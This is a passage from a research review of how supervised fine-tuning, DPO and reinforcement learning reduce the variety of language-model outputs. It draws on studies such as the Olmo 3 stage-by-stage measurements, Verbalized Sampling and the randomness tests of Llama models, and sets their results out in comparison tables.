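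Ranking by Borda count gives the same order as ranking by average benefit if people's tastes vary independently and in the same way for every answer. The two orders can differ when some answers are more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so tuning makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly and harms the minority a great deal, but a comparison records only which answer a person preferred, not how much it mattered to them. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

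A simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1 confirmed the effect. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. Each option from 0.8 up was worth twice its number to half of the people and nothing to the rest, so these divisive options had the highest average value. But by Borda count, a divisive option beats only about half of the alternatives, while the best uncontroversial option beats about 90%. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

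Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the simulation, it gave wide ranges to the divisive options, so developers could use it to find where a single score hides several peaks. Restoring those peaks would require another change, such as giving the reward model information about the reader or rewarding the chatbot for offering several answers.

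### Similar answers and unreliable heights

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar chatbots' answers to open-ended requests are and how accurately reward models score such answers. They selected 100 requests from real conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

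The original study compares these figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. A better baseline comes from *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), which compares answers to the same request that express different ideas. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains with the better baseline.

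Counting ideas also shows strong concentration in one well-known example. When Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, they saw two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 answers from 43 of the same models and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues also tested on newer models, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's.

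Neither study compares base models with their tuned versions, so the similarities could come from pretraining as well as preference tuning. If raters have a typicality bias, different models should converge on the same answers, because base models trained on similar text tend to assign the highest probability to similar answers. Shared training data could produce the same pattern without any bias among raters.

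The ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected bear more directly on the reward landscape. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers. The researchers correlated the average human judgements with scores from six leading reward models. The correlations were substantially lower among answers of similar quality and among answers on which people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people consider equally good, which leads training to overvalue one of them.

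Part of this fall is a statistical effect. Any imperfect measure correlates less well with quality when the differences in quality are small, just as a bathroom scale is worse at ranking people of nearly equal weight. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that reward models have a special weakness with ties. Either way, a reward model's random errors matter most in training when answers are equally good, and a small β magnifies those errors as much as real differences. A rugged task with many equal peaks could end up with one dominant peak because the reward model scored it too high by chance.

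### Asking for several answers at once

If tuning has only made good answers less probable, a different prompt might bring them back. In Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several responses, such as five coffee jokes, with a probability for each. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. When the prompt requests one joke, that response is a single familiar joke, but when it requests several jokes with probabilities, the typical response is a varied list. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues write that this relieves the pressure to give one typical answer.

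They compared asking for a single answer each time, asking for a plain list, and Verbalized Sampling, which asks for a list with probabilities. Each method produced the same total number of answers. For creative writing, they collected 30 outputs per prompt and measured the average distance in meaning between them. They also asked 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each, such as "Name a US state", and counted how many of the valid answers appeared among 100 responses. The table gives averages across models.

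| Task and measure | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance in meaning | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, distance in meaning | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, distance in meaning | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Open questions, valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

Variety rose on every task, roughly doubling for poems and jokes. On the open questions, 96% of responses were correct, compared with 100% when the models gave one answer at a time. Human raters also found the outputs more varied. On a scale from 1 to 4, their scores rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes, from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, and the basic version of the prompt lowered the quality of the smaller models' writing.

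The best estimate of how much variety remains after preference tuning comes from Tülu 3, because its developers released the model after each training stage. On poems, the 70-billion-parameter base model had a variety score of 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% when asked for one poem at a time, which is 24% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, it scored about 30%, which is 67% of the base model's score.

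Much of the missing variety was therefore still available from the tuned model. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without changing the prompt. In about 1.1 million poems, 16 models with downloadable weights often repeated themselves but also produced novel poems, which become visible in a large enough sample. Answers like these are better described as suppressed than erased, but someone who asks for one joke and reads one reply is unlikely to see a suppressed one.

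The size of the recovery also depends on the measure. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors to ask for something unexpected, the answers varied more in meaning, and the most common idea made up a smaller share of them. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. The open questions avoid this uncertainty because two different US states are clearly different answers.

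### Why a better prompt does not prove the cause

Verbalized Sampling should work whatever caused the loss of variety. Whether a model settled on one joke by chance during training or because 60% of raters preferred it, it would have to produce other jokes when asked for five different ones. As the model writes a list, the earlier jokes are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. The plain list has this advantage too, and it accounts for 59% to 95% of the improvement in the table. The stated probabilities add something, especially for stories, where human raters saw almost no gain from the plain list, but the results depend mostly on asking for several answers.

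The paper's mathematical argument assumes that a tuned model always gives its most probable response, then shows that this response could be a list whose stated probabilities match the base model's. Recovery is therefore possible, but the argument still doesn't establish that typicality bias caused the collapse or that training leads the model to state the right probabilities.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a similar recovery on tasks where familiarity should matter little. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Across five such tasks, they measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the requested distribution. The error was at least 0.43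 for every prompt that asked for one answer per call, but 0.03 when they asked for either a list of examples or the probabilities.

The problem also appears on a flat landscape. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o chose 7 in 97% of calls. Typicality bias could explain a favourite number, but it less easily explains another of the team's results. The average error rose from 0.20 in the base Mistral 7B to 0.45 in a tuned version whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF. Variety can evidently fall even when raters never compare answers.

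A direct test would train two models on the same comparisons, with the effect of typicality removed from one of the reward models. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work, but their Tülu results already limit how much the bias can explain in that family. When asked for one poem at a time, the model scored only 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, so about 70% of the loss came before it had learned anything from comparisons.

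## Where one family of models loses its variety

The Tülu 3 figures cover only poems. Testing the landscape account requires measuring how much variety the same models lose at each stage of training, on many kinds of task. Karouzos and colleagues measured this in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released a copy after each stage.

### Thirteen versions of one model

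The study covers 13 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One is the base model, and the others descend from it in three training lineages.

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They went through SFT on about 2.3 million example answers, DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same stages with different data, and their SFT started from the Think model that had finished SFT rather than the base model. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following format instructions, or a mixture.

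No human raters were involved in making the DPO pairs. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred answer in every Think pair came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected answer came from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. For Instruct, the developers added pairs judged by a GPT model. Reinforcement learning in both lineages combined automatic checks with another language model's scores for chat answers. Human raters' preference for familiar text could therefore have affected these stages only indirectly, through the models that replaced them.

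Karouzos and colleagues gave every version 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics problems, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, and measured the answers' variety of wording, distance in meaning, logical disagreement and Vendi score. For the Think models, they removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers. The percentages below refer to distance in meaning unless they concern accuracy or a judge's preferences.

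### The loss at each stage

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct both end up with about 1.8 effectively different answers out of 16, compared with 3.4 for the base model. Almost all of Think's drop happened during SFT, while Instruct lost a good part of its variety during DPO.

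Instruct's SFT increased variety, even though the model still ended 38% below the base level. It started from a model that had already lost 62%, and this second round of imitation brought variety up from 38% to 62% of the base level. Variety rose on 13 of the 15 tasks. SFT therefore reduced variety with one set of examples and restored some of it with another.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at the DPO stage to Think having already collapsed, while Instruct still had some variety to lose. They also suggest that DPO makes only small updates to a collapsed model because the chosen and rejected answers are both close to its usual output. This second explanation is doubtful here because the pairs come from two Qwen models of very different ability, and neither answer necessarily resembles what Think would write.

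Some of the variety that DPO removed from Instruct was probably not worth keeping. DPO removed 53% of the base variety from Instruct's news summaries, but a judge model chose its summaries over the reference summaries 95% of the time, up from 20% before DPO.

The RL-Zero models may have had little opportunity to lose variety, because training seems to have barely changed them on these tasks. They solved 50% to 61% of school arithmetic problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. However, the change may be larger than these tests show, because *Olmo 3* reports a sharp improvement on competition mathematics after the same kind of training, with prompts adapted to that training.

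On algebra, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and a Think model with its written reasoning switched off both solved about 49% of the problems, but the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as varied. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain Think's loss of variety.

### Why imitation is a problem for the landscape account

SFT gives the model answers to imitate without ranking them, so there is no reward landscape to maximize over. The loss is smallest when the model's probability for each answer equals that answer's share of the examples for the prompt. A perfectly trained model would therefore have exactly the same variety as its examples.

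Suppose a base model tells four equally good coffee jokes equally often, and a teacher model tells one of them, the mugging joke, 90% of the time. A student that copies the teacher perfectly will see its average originality fall from 0.75 to 0.19. If the teacher told all four jokes equally often, the student's originality would stay at 0.75. The jokes are equally good in both cases, so the shape of the task landscape cannot explain the difference.

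There are ways to describe imitation in terms of reward. *GFT* (2026) shows that SFT can be rewritten as reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which only the example answer earns. Averaged over the examples for one prompt, the update becomes

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{q(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

The right-hand side has the form of a reinforcement learning update in which an answer's reward is its share of the examples divided by the model's current probability for it. At the start of training, the reward is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 for the mugging joke and about 0.13 for each of the others. The mugging joke's reward falls as the model learns to tell it more often, and once the model matches the teacher, every joke has a reward of 1. The reward landscape therefore changes throughout training and ends up flat, and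 the rewards never depend on how good the jokes are.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proves that SFT implicitly learns a reward for each token that accounts for the examples. That reward still comes entirely from what the teachers wrote, so it can reflect their habits but can't show that the answers they left out were worse.

Quality could still have affected training through the choice of examples. The Olmo developers discarded programs that failed tests and answers that broke the prompt's format rules, which removed the low-quality parts of the landscape before imitation began. Think's examples came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning. If rewards had already narrowed the range of these models' answers, Think would have inherited that narrower range by imitating them.

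According to *Olmo 3*, the two teachers also supplied different kinds of examples, with most of the mathematics, code and instruction-following answers coming from QwQ-32B and the chat and safety answers from DeepSeek R1. So for many kinds of prompt, Think was trained on answers from only one model. The developers included up to 16 answers to some prompts, but these show only one teacher's variety. Karouzos and colleagues think this sameness caused the large loss of variety at SFT. Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not measure how varied the teachers' answers were.

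They also attribute Instruct's partial recovery to a wider range of sources, listing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. But the developers say they replaced answers from the two older models with new ones from GPT-4.1. Instruct's examples also differ in other ways, such as having no written reasoning, so the number of sources may not explain the recovery.

In practice, a student may become less varied than its examples. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give two reasons. A model trained on a fairly small dataset tends to learn the common patterns and neglect the rare ones, and it also forgets answers it knew from pretraining. It might therefore stop telling a joke that makes up 3% of the examples, or one that appears only in the pretraining text. They designed a training loss that gives more weight to tokens the model underpredicts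 and discourages overconfidence. Models trained with this loss gave more varied answers of similar quality. This result supports their explanation but doesn't separate the effects of the two causes.

### What happens on different tasks

The stage results show that something other than reward can remove variety, but landscape shape could still predict which tasks lose the most. The next table gives the base model's distance in meaning on eight of the tasks and the share of that distance each final model kept, with an average for the six RL-Zero models.

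| Task | Base model | Think kept | Instruct kept | RL-Zero kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 43% | 39% | 95% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 62% | 51% | 92% |
| Format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 56% | 44% | 92% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.319 | 46% | 35% | 76% |
| Real user requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 52% | 35% | 89% |
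| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 22% | 22% | 95% |

Within mathematics, the results seem to support Gabora. School arithmetic problems usually have one dominant method, and after SFT Think kept only 36% of the base model's variety on them, compared with 54% on the harder geometry problems. This fits her account of single-peaked tasks because Think had come much closer to the peak on arithmetic, with 92% accuracy compared with 50% on geometry.

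But a model that gets half its geometry problems wrong can also produce a wider variety of wrong answers. Among correct solutions alone, Think kept 44% of the base model's variety on arithmetic and 55% on geometry, which narrows the gap from 18 points to 11. The remaining gap is consistent with geometry allowing more good methods, though two sets of problems are a small basis for that conclusion.

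On average, Think and Instruct both kept less of their variety on open-ended tasks than on mathematics. If landscape shape were the main influence on the size of the loss, they should have kept more. Stories have many good versions, and questions about contested values have several defensible answers, so a model could keep its variety on both without giving up quality. Yet Think lost about 63% on stories and 78% on PRISM. It kept an average of 45% on the three mathematics tasks and 39% on the four open-ended ones (Alpaca, WildBench, stories and PRISM), while Instruct kept 45% and 32%.

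The choice of measure makes some difference. By the Vendi score, stories fell from 6.9 effectively different answers to 2.6, and arithmetic fell from 2.1 to 1.3. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1, so if we count only the answers beyond the first, both tasks lost about 73%. Even by this count, having many peaks did not protect the stories' variety. Think's stories remained more varied than its arithmetic, as expected for a task with more good answers, but they had been more varied to begin with.

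Such losses are consistent with Gabora's account if training misses good answers, but we can't tell from the story results whether it did. A judge model preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so many of the lost stories may have been worse, and there was no standard of quality for counting how many good ones disappeared. The models also still told logically different stories. On PRISM, Think's answers often contradicted one another even though they scored as similar in meaning, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected several points of view or inconsistency.

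A model may also settle on the wrong peak, like Gabora's expert who relies on familiar methods. Think lost 79% of its variety on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers instead of a single answer lowered its accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%, which Karouzos and colleagues see as convergence on the misconception. But the same vote lowered the base model's accuracy by nearly as much, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so the misconceptions were evidently already common in the model's answers before tuning.

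Comparing the RL-Zero models shows how variety changes with the type of reward when training involves no imitation. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of their variety on average, those rewarded for working code kept 88%, and those rewarded for mathematics fell in between. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that a more specific reward leaves less variety. This agrees with the landscape account, since many texts can satisfy a format rule but far fewer programs pass a set of tests.

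The ordering is fragile, though. The model with the mixed reward, which should be the least specific, kept only about 87% of its variety. The 99% average for format instructions falls to 93% without one task, predicting a program's output, on which variety doubled. A version trained for longer on code kept 98% on Alpaca, compared with 56% for the first version. When runs with the same kind of reward differ this much, differences of a few points are hard to attribute to the reward's shape.

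None of the 15 tasks has a flat landscape, as a request for a random digit would, so the study does not test Gabora's account for tasks of that kind.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with automatic checks, to separate the loss of good answers from the removal of wrong ones. The part of the drop that also appears among correct answers is a real loss of variety, and the rest comes from removing errors.

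On format instructions, for example, the distance between all answers fell from 0.349 in the base model to 0.196 in Think. The distance between answers that followed the instructions fell almost as much, from 0.333 to 0.187, so most of the lost variety was in acceptable answers.

| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Arithmetic, algebra and geometry | 57–64% |
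| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

These shares come from the paper's text, but the averages it reports give somewhat different ones. For Think, the averages imply about 95% on format instructions, 70% on mathematics and 65% on MBPP. The two sets of shares differ most on MBPP, where a comparison of program structure supports the higher figure. This comparison scores the difference between two programs from 0 to 1, and the average score among correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

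The low share for HumanEval is also uncertain because measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two of them for the same prompt, and the base model solved few of these problems. The paper reports the base model's success rate as 2% in one place and 18% in another. The comparison therefore includes only problems the base model solved, which are probably the easier ones.

Format instructions provide the clearest evidence that the tuned models lost good answers on a task that has many. An enormous number of texts can satisfy a rule such as a word limit, and all of them score equally well, yet the tuned models concentrated on a few kinds. The check measures only whether a text follows the rule, so some of the lost texts could have been dull or unhelpful.

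Each arithmetic problem has one correct number, so a loss of variety there means that the explanations became more alike. During Instruct's reinforcement learning stage, accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, while the distance among correct solutions fell from 0.137 to 0.074. A reduction in errors cannot explain that fall, since the distance is measured only among correct solutions. This may be an example of the competition among equally rewarded answers that the GRPO equations describe.

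This kind of narrowing has a practical drawback even when every explanation is correct. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent. On arithmetic, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had less room to improve, but 16 nearly identical solutions also provide little independent evidence.

### Answering without written reasoning

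Think might give similar answers because it always reasons before answering. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues took the Think models from all three stages and started each response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer directly.

Removing the written reasoning did not bring back the final model's missing variety, which hardly changed on most tasks. Excluding the three summarisation tasks, the average distance in meaning between outputs was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. The reasoning was helping the model get answers right, since accuracy fell without it by 18 points on arithmetic and by 32 on geometry and HumanEval.

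The paper's own figures show some recovery on summaries, although it reports none on any task. On Reddit posts, the distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose on both sets of news articles. The summaries also got worse. The share that the judge preferred to the references fell from 38% to 13% on the Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on one of the news sets. This looks more like a return of poor summaries than of good ones that tuning had suppressed.

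Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training has built the collapse into the model's weights and that changes made when the model is used cannot repair it on their own. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because it rules out only one such change, and asking for several answers at once recovered much of the variety in Tülu's poems. The experiment also covers only final answers, so the model may still reach the same answer by different routes in its written reasoning.

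### Limits of the comparison

All these results come from one family of models at one size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that the loss of variety from SFT worsens with scale, so the loss may be greater in models larger than the 7 billion parameters tested here. The amount lost at each stage also depends on the training recipe. More varied examples, or preference pairs from human raters, could change how much of the loss occurs in SFT and how much in DPO.

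The lineages differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the data. Instruct was trained to use software tools, had different preference pairs, and began as a partly trained Think model. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one base model on the same prompts, changing only how many teachers wrote the answers.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model in the main comparison at a temperature of 0.6. They also tested the base model at its recommended setting of 1.0 and found that the lower temperature reduced its variety by about 11%. This reduction is small compared with the 62% loss at SFT, but they did not repeat the check on the tuned models. Some test prompts also overlap with the training data, by as much as 30% for HumanEval, which could lead a model to repeat memorised answers. The broad pattern was the same on tasks with almost no overlap.

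The most serious gap in the landscape account is that nobody measured the shape of any of these landscapes. The view that arithmetic is single-peaked and stories are rugged rests on reasoning about the tasks, as do Gabora's own examples. Measuring the shapes would require quality ratings for many different answers to the same prompt, including answers that the tuned models no longer give.

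## Whether the loss differs between kinds of task in other studies

Olmo 3 kept less of its variety on open-ended tasks than on mathematics, although the landscape account suggests that open-ended tasks should lose less variety. Other studies cover different models and more kinds of task, but many compare tuned models with people instead of with the same models before tuning, which limits what they can show about tuning.

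In 2023, Kirk and colleagues made the earliest controlled comparison, testing versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after SFT and after RLHF to isolate the effect of preference tuning. RLHF reduced the variety of summaries, both within a prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to the variety of responses to general instructions. This fits Gabora's account to some extent, because a summary has to stay close to its source while many instructions leave more room. But comparing two tasks with different training data is a weak test of that account, and the study is now mainly of historical interest because current models go through much more tuning.

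### Eight kinds of task

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight types by what would make two responses meaningfully different to a user. The paper does not discuss landscapes. The last column of the table gives a likely shape for each type, based on this report's judgement and not on measurement.

| Type of task | Example | What can usefully vary | Likely landscape |
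|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing | Single-peaked |
| Any of several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer | Flat among valid answers |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die | The option | Flat among valid answers |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method | Single-peaked in answers, rugged in methods |
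| Practical or design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution | Rugged, perhaps with few good peaks |
| Factual explanation | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The perspective | One broad peak or several |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, form | Rugged |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The viewpoint | Rugged, with different peaks for different people |

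The divisor problem shows why a task can need two labels. Its only correct answer is nine, so the landscape has one peak if we place outputs by their final answer. But there are at least two ways to find that answer. One is to list the divisors in pairs, starting with 1 and 196, then 2 and 98. Another is to write 196 as 2² × 7² and multiply (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). The landscape therefore has several peaks if we place outputs by method, and a model that always factorises has lost at least one of them.

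Some of the other labels are debatable. The die has a flat landscape only among its six faces, because nine is a wrong answer. An explanation of Newton's fame has to get the facts right, but it can start from gravity, optics or calculus.

The type of task also affects how well the usual measures work. Jain and colleagues had 11 people judge whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Distance in meaning, measured with embeddings, correlated at 0.78 with the majority's judgements overall, but at only 0.43 on questions with one correct answer. Language models given a definition suited to each type of task did better, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The figures for single types are rough because each type had only 15 pairs, and the study left out mathematics because the judges lacked the training for it. The results still suggest caution about comparisons of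 embedding distance across tasks, such as those in the Olmo 3 study.

### When any valid answer will do

Random choice is a clean test of the prediction that tuning preserves variety on flat tasks. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran this test on Llama 3.1, Meta's family of open models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the base models with two sets of models tuned from them, Meta's own and Tülu 3 after each of its three training stages.

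They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. The tuned models were at least roughly ten times further from it by χ², a standard measure of the gap between observed and expected counts. The tuned models favoured 7, and Meta's versions chose it most of the time. But 7 was already the base models' most common answer, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, as it would if raters had a typicality bias.

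West and Potts raised the sampling temperature of the 8-billion-parameter tuned models until their next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The tuned models' valid answers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added randomness went into invalid outputs.

Asking for ten numbers at once helped more. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned models then spread their picks more evenly across the numbers than the base model did, partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random picks from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. Yet for every tuned model, the most common result was a sequence with no repeats. Asking for a list can therefore restore an even spread while the picks remain non-random.

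This predictability is a disadvantage in competitive games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the probability of each move and countered the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
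|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu after reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The Tülu rows show the effect of preference tuning separately from that of the imitation training before it. SFT lowered all four scores, and DPO then lowered them by a further 10 to 13 points in rock-paper-scissors and 32 to 36 points in hide-and-seek. Preference tuning therefore reduced variety on a task where the favoured choices were no better than the others.

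The hiding places are equally good only while the model uses them equally often. Once it favours one, that place becomes the worst choice. This makes the label "flat" debatable, but it also means that the models became less varied in a task that rewarded variety.

The prediction for flat tasks fails here, probably because the training signal was not flat. Preference data consist largely of requests where some answers are better than others. A model trained on them may learn to settle on one answer and do the same when asked for a random number. If so, the landscape of the task the model is given matters less than the landscapes of the tasks it trained on.

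NoveltyBench covers a wider range of requests with many valid answers. It tested 20 leading models and found less variety than among human writers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Neither comparison measures the effect of tuning. The benchmark also mixes several landscapes. Jain and colleagues sorted its 100 curated prompts and counted 16 that ask for any correct answer, 14 that ask for a random choice, 23 that ask for creative writing and 44 that ask for advice or opinions. A model's overall score therefore depends mostly on the last two groups, which are rugged tasks.

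### When one answer is best

On questions with a single correct answer, variety is usually a sign of error. In one example from Jain and colleagues, one response names Apache Hadoop as the winner of the 2014 ACM Software System Award and another names Eclipse, so at least one is wrong.

The researchers drew five responses to each of 344 prompts from five chat models. On factual questions, the models gave about two different answers on average when the researchers raised the temperature or asked in general terms for different responses. When told that there was only one correct answer, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Many of these repeated answers were probably wrong, because most of the questions came from SimpleQA, and GPT-4o answers fewer than 40% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

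Mathematics problems gave a different result because the methods could still vary. Asking for different responses in general did not produce different methods, but asking for different problem-solving strategies produced two or three among the five responses. The tuned models could therefore still use these methods, but rarely did unless specifically prompted for different strategies. The study did not include base models, so it doesn't show how many methods were common before tuning.

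Writing computer code is another task where one answer may be best, if speed matters. Fan Wu, Emily Black and Varun Chandrasekaran studied it in their 2025 conference paper, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They use "generative monoculture" to mean that a model's outputs vary less than the human-written data available for the same task. In their tests, models produced efficient programs more often than people did, but the programs were also more alike. Gabora's account predicts this result if one algorithm is clearly the fastest. Describing code as a task with one best answer is less convincing for problems that several equally fast algorithms can solve.

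The same researchers found that models wrote mostly positive book reviews, even of books that had divided readers. This narrowing is less welcome than agreement on the fastest algorithm, which helps the user, because it hides a real difference of opinion. The researchers suspect that alignment is the cause, but their main comparison is with human writing.

### When many answers are good

For a rugged task, West and Potts collected four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones from three 70-billion-parameter models: the base model, Meta's tuned version and the final Tülu model. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, making 720 comparisons in total.

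The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant. Its poems also had the lowest median rank for overall preference, although one came first on its topic. Preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Originality therefore had little relation to preference, as one would expect on a rugged landscape. Raters who prefer pleasant poems would still steer training towards the region of the landscape where those poems lie.

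The contest measured the originality of single poems, not the variety of each model's output, but the poems the researchers printed suggest that variety fell too. One tuned model's five coffee poems all open with either "Rich aroma fills the air" or "Steaming cup, aromatic delight", and its five sleep poems all begin with the word "Softly". The base model's poems on these topics begin in ten different ways.

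Jain and colleagues also had language models grade the quality of each response from 1 to 5 against a checklist for its prompt. These scores allow a more direct look at Gabora's trade-off. The next table compares ordinary sampling from GPT-4o at temperature 1 with two ways of requesting variety. In one, the model wrote a response and was then asked for different ones, one at a time. In the other, it wrote five different responses at once. Both requests specified the kind of difference that suits the task.

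| Type of task | Ordinary sampling | Different responses in turn | Five responses at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of several correct answers | 4.65 | 4.81 | 4.72 |
| Random choice | 4.58 | 4.33 | 4.32 |
| Problem with one solution | 3.98 | 3.97 | 3.47 |
| Creative writing | 4.78 | 4.63 | 4.45 |
| Advice or opinion | 4.78 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Practical problem | 4.66 | 4.26 | 3.66 |
| Factual explanation | 4.41 | 4.00 | 3.39 |

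Extra variety did not lower quality when any correct answer would do, and lowered it only a little in creative writing. It lowered quality much more on practical problems and factual explanations. This roughly matches the pattern Gabora describes, if practical problems have fewer good solutions than they seem to.

One of the practical problems supports that reading. The task is to tighten a loose door knob when none of the available tools fit its star-shaped screws. One response suggests turning the screws with pliers. Another suggests wrapping a rubber band around the knob, but says this won't tighten the screws. The task allows many solutions in principle, but the second of these is already much worse than the first.

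Advice fits less well, because many different gifts or opinions are defensible, yet the score fell by about 0.65 under both methods. The graders may have favoured conventional advice, or the first suggestion may have been the best. The last column also has a technical weakness, because five responses had to share a limit of 1,024 tokens, which left less room for detail. The limit doesn't affect the middle column in the same way, and the drop there is still larger for practical problems than for creative writing.

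Jain and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between variety and quality becomes negligible when both are measured in ways that suit the task. For GPT-4o, that conclusion depends on averaging over types of task with quite different results. The scores also come from one finished model, so they test Gabora's claim about landscapes but not whether landscapes predict the effect of tuning.

### When people want different answers

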